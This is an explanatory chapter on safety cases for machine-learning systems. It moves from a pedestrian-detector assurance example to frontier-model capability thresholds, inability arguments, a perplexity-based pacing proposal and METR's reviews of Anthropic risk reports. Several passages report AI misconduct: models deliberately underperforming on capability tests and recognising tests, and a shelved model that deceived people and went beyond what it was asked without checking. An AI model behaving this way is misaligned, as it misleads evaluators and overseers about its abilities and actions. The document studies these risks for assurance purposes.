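The vehicle's engineers have options that the component's developers lack. They might add a camera with a wider view for people at the edge of the image. But they could hardly exclude construction workers from the operating domain, because the car would have to recognise the workers to know that it had left the domain. So the developers would have to add work clothes to the training images and then test the new version on a different figure in unfamiliar clothing.

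### Recording doubts and confidence

A safety case collects reasons to believe its claims. To balance this, its writers can record reasons for doubt, often called defeaters, beside the claims they weaken. Each defeater needs a test or argument that could settle it. The table shows some possible defeaters for SMIRK.

| Doubt | Claim it weakens | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The anomaly detector may reject people in other unfamiliar clothes | Satisfaction | A test with many more figures |
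| 93% accuracy may be too low to prevent collisions | Validity | Simulations with a component that only just reaches 93% |
| The car may brake too late for people who appear suddenly | Assumption about the whole system | Measurements of the delay in the radar and brakes |
| Real objects may look more like people than cones and cubes do | Validity | Tests with animals, signs and other roadside objects |

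Some doubts will remain unresolved at release. The writers then have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and state who accepted it. Deleting these doubts from the safety case would make it look stronger without changing the evidence.

AMLAS allows for such reasoning by marking assurance claim points in its diagrams, where readers need a further argument about how much confidence to place in the data or the training process. Paterson and colleagues also suggest confidence arguments for the descriptions of the system and its environment, but leave them out of the pattern for clarity.

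Reviewers can calculate confidence in claims based on tests. SMIRK's independent test used many images but only three people. If all three had passed, and had been a random sample of the people on the road, the arithmetic for failure-free tests would give 95% confidence only that fewer than 63% of people have an appearance that makes SMIRK fail. More images of the same three people would not change that figure.

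Confidence in the validity claim is mostly a judgement, but putting a number on it can still be useful. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in the satisfaction claim and 70% confident in the validity claim. The argument needs both claims to be true, and the reviewers' confidence that they are is between 65% and 70%, regardless of how the claims depend on each other. More testing might raise confidence in the satisfaction claim to 99%, but the combined figure still could not exceed 70%, so the project would gain more from finding out whether its threshold is right.

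People are often poor at estimating such probabilities, and a manufacturer has an incentive to overestimate them. A figure of 70% given without a reason is no more informative than the word "probably". Reviewers can use these numbers to compare claims and decide where to look for more evidence, but they should not treat the product of ten guesses as a measured probability of safety.

### Questions for a reviewer

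1. Which hazard does each threshold control, and what rate of that hazard is acceptable?
2. Where did the number come from, and do the original speed, camera and frame rate match this system?
3. Has anyone tested the system with a component that only just meets its threshold?
4. Can a component meet one requirement and still be likely to fail another?
5. Do the limits and denominators in the test report match the written requirements?
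6. How many different people, places or objects do the test images show?
7. Which slice has the worst result after all monitors and filters are active?
8. What would count as a failed system test, and would a collision count?
9. Which doubts remain open, and who accepted them?

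## Boundaries for general-purpose models

SMIRK has one task, recognising a pedestrian ahead, and its developers could list the road, lighting and speed conditions in which it has to work. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can summarise a contract, write software and operate a computer. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS is mainly for conventional models. Four things that AMLAS relies on are missing for general-purpose models.

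A general-purpose model has no fixed task. Engineers derived the stop-sign requirements from one hazard, a car that enters a junction without stopping, but a language model has different hazards in each use, and people invent new uses after release.

The inputs have no clear limit either. A user can enter almost any text or image, so engineers have no operational design domain to divide into situations such as rain at night.

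Nobody knows in advance how often each kind of request will occur. Some users also look for requests that make the model fail, whereas the stop signs a detector sees are not normally chosen to defeat it. A person who finds a wording that bypasses the model's safeguards can use it repeatedly and publish it, so the failure rate on ordinary requests is a poor measure of the risk.

People also disagree about what an error is. Correct instructions for growing a dangerous virus may be useful to a laboratory technician, but they may also help someone plan an attack. Smith and colleagues' category of accurate but dangerous outputs covers this case, although a tester cannot recognise the danger from the output alone.

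### Giving the model a narrow job

Designers can restore most of what is missing by restricting what the model does. Suppose the shuttle operator uses a language model only to read temporary notices, such as "no entry from 7 to 9 am". The task is fixed, the operator can photograph a sample of real notices, and an error can be defined as a wrong reading. Conventional software can limit the model to three outputs: keep to the route, take a detour or ask a person.

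*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes this approach for machines that contain general-purpose models. Engineers put an explicit boundary around the model, verify what they can specify formally, and test the remaining assumptions. They also use a Simplex design, which is similar to the ECSS safety cage: a simpler, trusted controller takes over when the learned part leaves its safe limits. The paper argues that engineers need not verify the whole model before using it in this way. It is a research agenda, so there is still little evidence that the approach works.

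The operator usually rents the model from another company, and an update can change the model's answers to every notice. The operator therefore needs either a frozen version or a new test after each update.

A company that releases a model for general use cannot rely on this approach, because it does not control the systems that other people will put the model into.

### Capability thresholds

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, use a different kind of boundary called a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons.

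To test for this ability, developers can have some novices work through a simulation of the main steps with the model and others without it, then compare their success rates. Suppose 5 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 12 of 100 with it. The difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 15. If the threshold were an increase of 10 points, the model's state would be undetermined.

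A stop-sign detector is acceptable because it does its job well, so underestimating it by testing on unusually difficult images is a cautious mistake. But a model below a capability threshold is acceptable because it does something badly, so underestimating its abilities makes it look safer than it is. This can happen when testers give a language model poor instructions or too few attempts, or when the model deliberately underperforms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

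Crossing the threshold changes what the developer has to show, as a stricter severity class does for an aircraft system, but it doesn't make the model unacceptable. Unlike the frontier frameworks, aviation also sets a permitted failure rate for each class.

Three company frameworks and one European document illustrate this. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act.

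| Framework | Boundary | What makes the risk acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm; "Critical" capability could open new ones | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment | A safety case showing that the risk is down to an acceptable level |
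| Anthropic | Thresholds that include automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons | A reasoned judgement, set out in a risk report |
| EU code | Measurable risk tiers based on capability, at least one of which the model has not reached | Criteria that the developer chooses and justifies, with a safety margin |

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This definition specifies the size of the harm but sets no limit on its probability. The EU code requires measurable risk tiers but lets developers choose the levels, so two companies can accept different risks from similar models. EU approval rules likewise let vehicle manufacturers accept different risks from similar vehicles.

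The consequences of crossing a boundary also vary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a dispute over the third version of Anthropic's policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that the new version drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A boundary that the company can cross without stopping gives outsiders less assurance, though flexibility has some value when nobody knows which safeguards a future model will need.

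Frameworks can also leave out the evidence that safeguards work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Amazon's framework 0% for evidence that its assurance processes are sufficient and 10% for stating the assumptions behind them. Amazon's senior leaders review the assurance for each safeguard before release, but the framework does not specify what would convince them.

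### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

A safety case for a model below its threshold usually takes the form of an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, divide the argument into six premises:

1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has identified ways in which users or the model itself could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted the model.
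2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, safer substitutes chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever relevant ability the model has.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks while it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
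6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful plans as users and the model are.

Only the third premise is a test result. The second resembles the AMLAS validity claim because it connects something testers can measure to the harm they want to prevent. The sixth has no close equivalent in the stop-sign example because that example has no adversary trying to outwit the engineers.

Repeated attempts make even the third premise hard to support. If a model fails a proxy task in 50 independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 6%. But a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 50 attempts about 60% of the time. An attacker who could make 1,000 attempts with that model and recognise a correct answer would almost certainly obtain one.

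*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, in which the developer breaks the top claim into capability red lines and shows that the model crosses none of them. The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper does not claim that such a case would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

Some inability arguments wrongly use refusal as evidence of inability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) illustrates an "intrinsic argument" with a model that cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies it, but supports this with training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still have the knowledge, and further training can remove the refusal. Clymer and colleagues avoid this mistake by requiring the model to still fail at dangerous tasks after fine-tuning. A developer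 who relies on refusals should present them as a safeguard and test how easily attackers can bypass them.

### The perplexity dispute

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements rather than on a list of dangerous tasks. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for common limits.

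Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. The text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually occur, its log-perplexity is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Better prediction lowers the figure, so a limit on progress is a minimum perplexity. The proposal applies it to the model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

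OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he published Anthropic's own trend and offered to work on shared measures. He considers pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He argued against using it as a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies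 towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and reward.

The strongest evidence for the first objection comes from OpenAI's models. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might therefore have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

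A company under such a limit could game it, because the company benefits from a worse score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. One such token in the test makes the model's perplexity infinite. A less obvious version would also work. Suppose 1 token in 100 contains a Z, and the model gives each a probability of one in a million instead of one half. Its log-perplexity rises by 0.13, which would hide about ten months of progress at the 2026 rate if OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms.

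Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice crude tricks, but they see harder cases, such as a company changing its training objective or how it divides text into tokens. They also warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods during a pause and use them all at once when the limit changes. They still support the proposal as part of a wider set of limits, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it is at least a concrete number.

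That advantage does not make perplexity a safety threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. Pachocki himself says one difficulty is that the measure is far removed from actionable evaluations. Like the mean average precision of 0.90 for stop signs, perplexity helps to compare models, but nobody has derived the limit from a harm. It is more useful as a warning that a model has improved enough to need new capability tests.

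### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help.

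This boundary concerned behaviour rather than capability, and it worked like an acceptance threshold in that OpenAI tested a candidate and rejected it. The rejection meant giving up a planned release, which suggests that the threshold was more than a formality. However, the reasons Jain gave are qualitative. Without the required score, outsiders cannot calculate how far the model fell short or tell whether OpenAI held GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, to the same standard.

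A decision about release also comes late for models that work as agents, because employees may already be using them to write code and run experiments. Such a model can do harm inside the company before any customer sees it. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe in both settings. A boundary on internal use would need its own threshold and monitors.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

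Anthropic's August report is close to a safety case. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend, rests on eight claims. Three of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown, severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that the company has considered enough threats. This work grew out of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk.

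Four lines of evidence support the claim about unknown misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. How much they prove together depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. If a reviewer starts with a 20% probability that a model is misaligned, and each line of evidence divides the odds by three, four independent lines reduce the probability to about 0.3%. If all four depend on the same assumption, and so count as one, the probability is still about 8%. Correlated frames cause the same problem in the runway example, but here nobody has a large enough set of known misaligned models to measure the correlation.

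Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

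The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was relatively light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it required no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A reviewer with access to the models and test records might have found more support for the argument or more problems with it.

METR's reviews of a separate risk, that models could automate AI research, show how quickly an argument from limited capability can weaken. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR needed later evidence, including its own evaluations, to reach its conclusion.

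By November, METR had agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since the previous report. Such a change can be justified, but a reviewer needs results against both thresholds to see whether it altered the conclusion.

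### Does safety-case practice carry over?

METR's reviews are good evidence in favour of written safety cases. Because Anthropic wrote down its claims and evidence, METR could find a miscounted answer, an unsupported step and a correct conclusion that rested on the wrong reasons. METR could not have found any of these in a list of benchmark scores. A company that writes a safety case must also state its assumptions, such as how well its red team can imitate real attackers.

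General-purpose models lack a definition of error and estimates of how often each situation occurs, and these gaps are a bigger obstacle to this method than the models' statistical basis. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) argues that the statistical basis of language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs, and cites Koopman's view that machine learning breaks the usual process of refining requirements and checking each level against them. But a stop-sign detector is statistical too, and engineers can still give it an error limit and test it because they know what an error is and roughly how often each situation occurs.

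Another objection is that the developer chooses the threats, thresholds and tests, and then writes the argument. Vehicle manufacturers have some of the same freedom, but an approval authority must accept the remaining risk before they can sell the vehicle in the EU. Without an independent judge, a frontier safety case can end up supporting a decision the company has already made. Anthropic's use of METR reduces this problem, but METR lacks the independence of an approval authority because the company can veto its report.

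Writing safety cases for general-purpose models seems useful for exposing weak reasoning, but these cases don't seem to warrant the confidence people place in one for an aircraft or a railway signal. A developer also can't keep reusing an argument from inability as models improve, so the case should state when it expires, for example at the next training run, after a set rise in capability scores, or when users gain access to new tools. After that, the developer has to show that safeguards and alignment training are enough, and METR found the evidence for those the least convincing.
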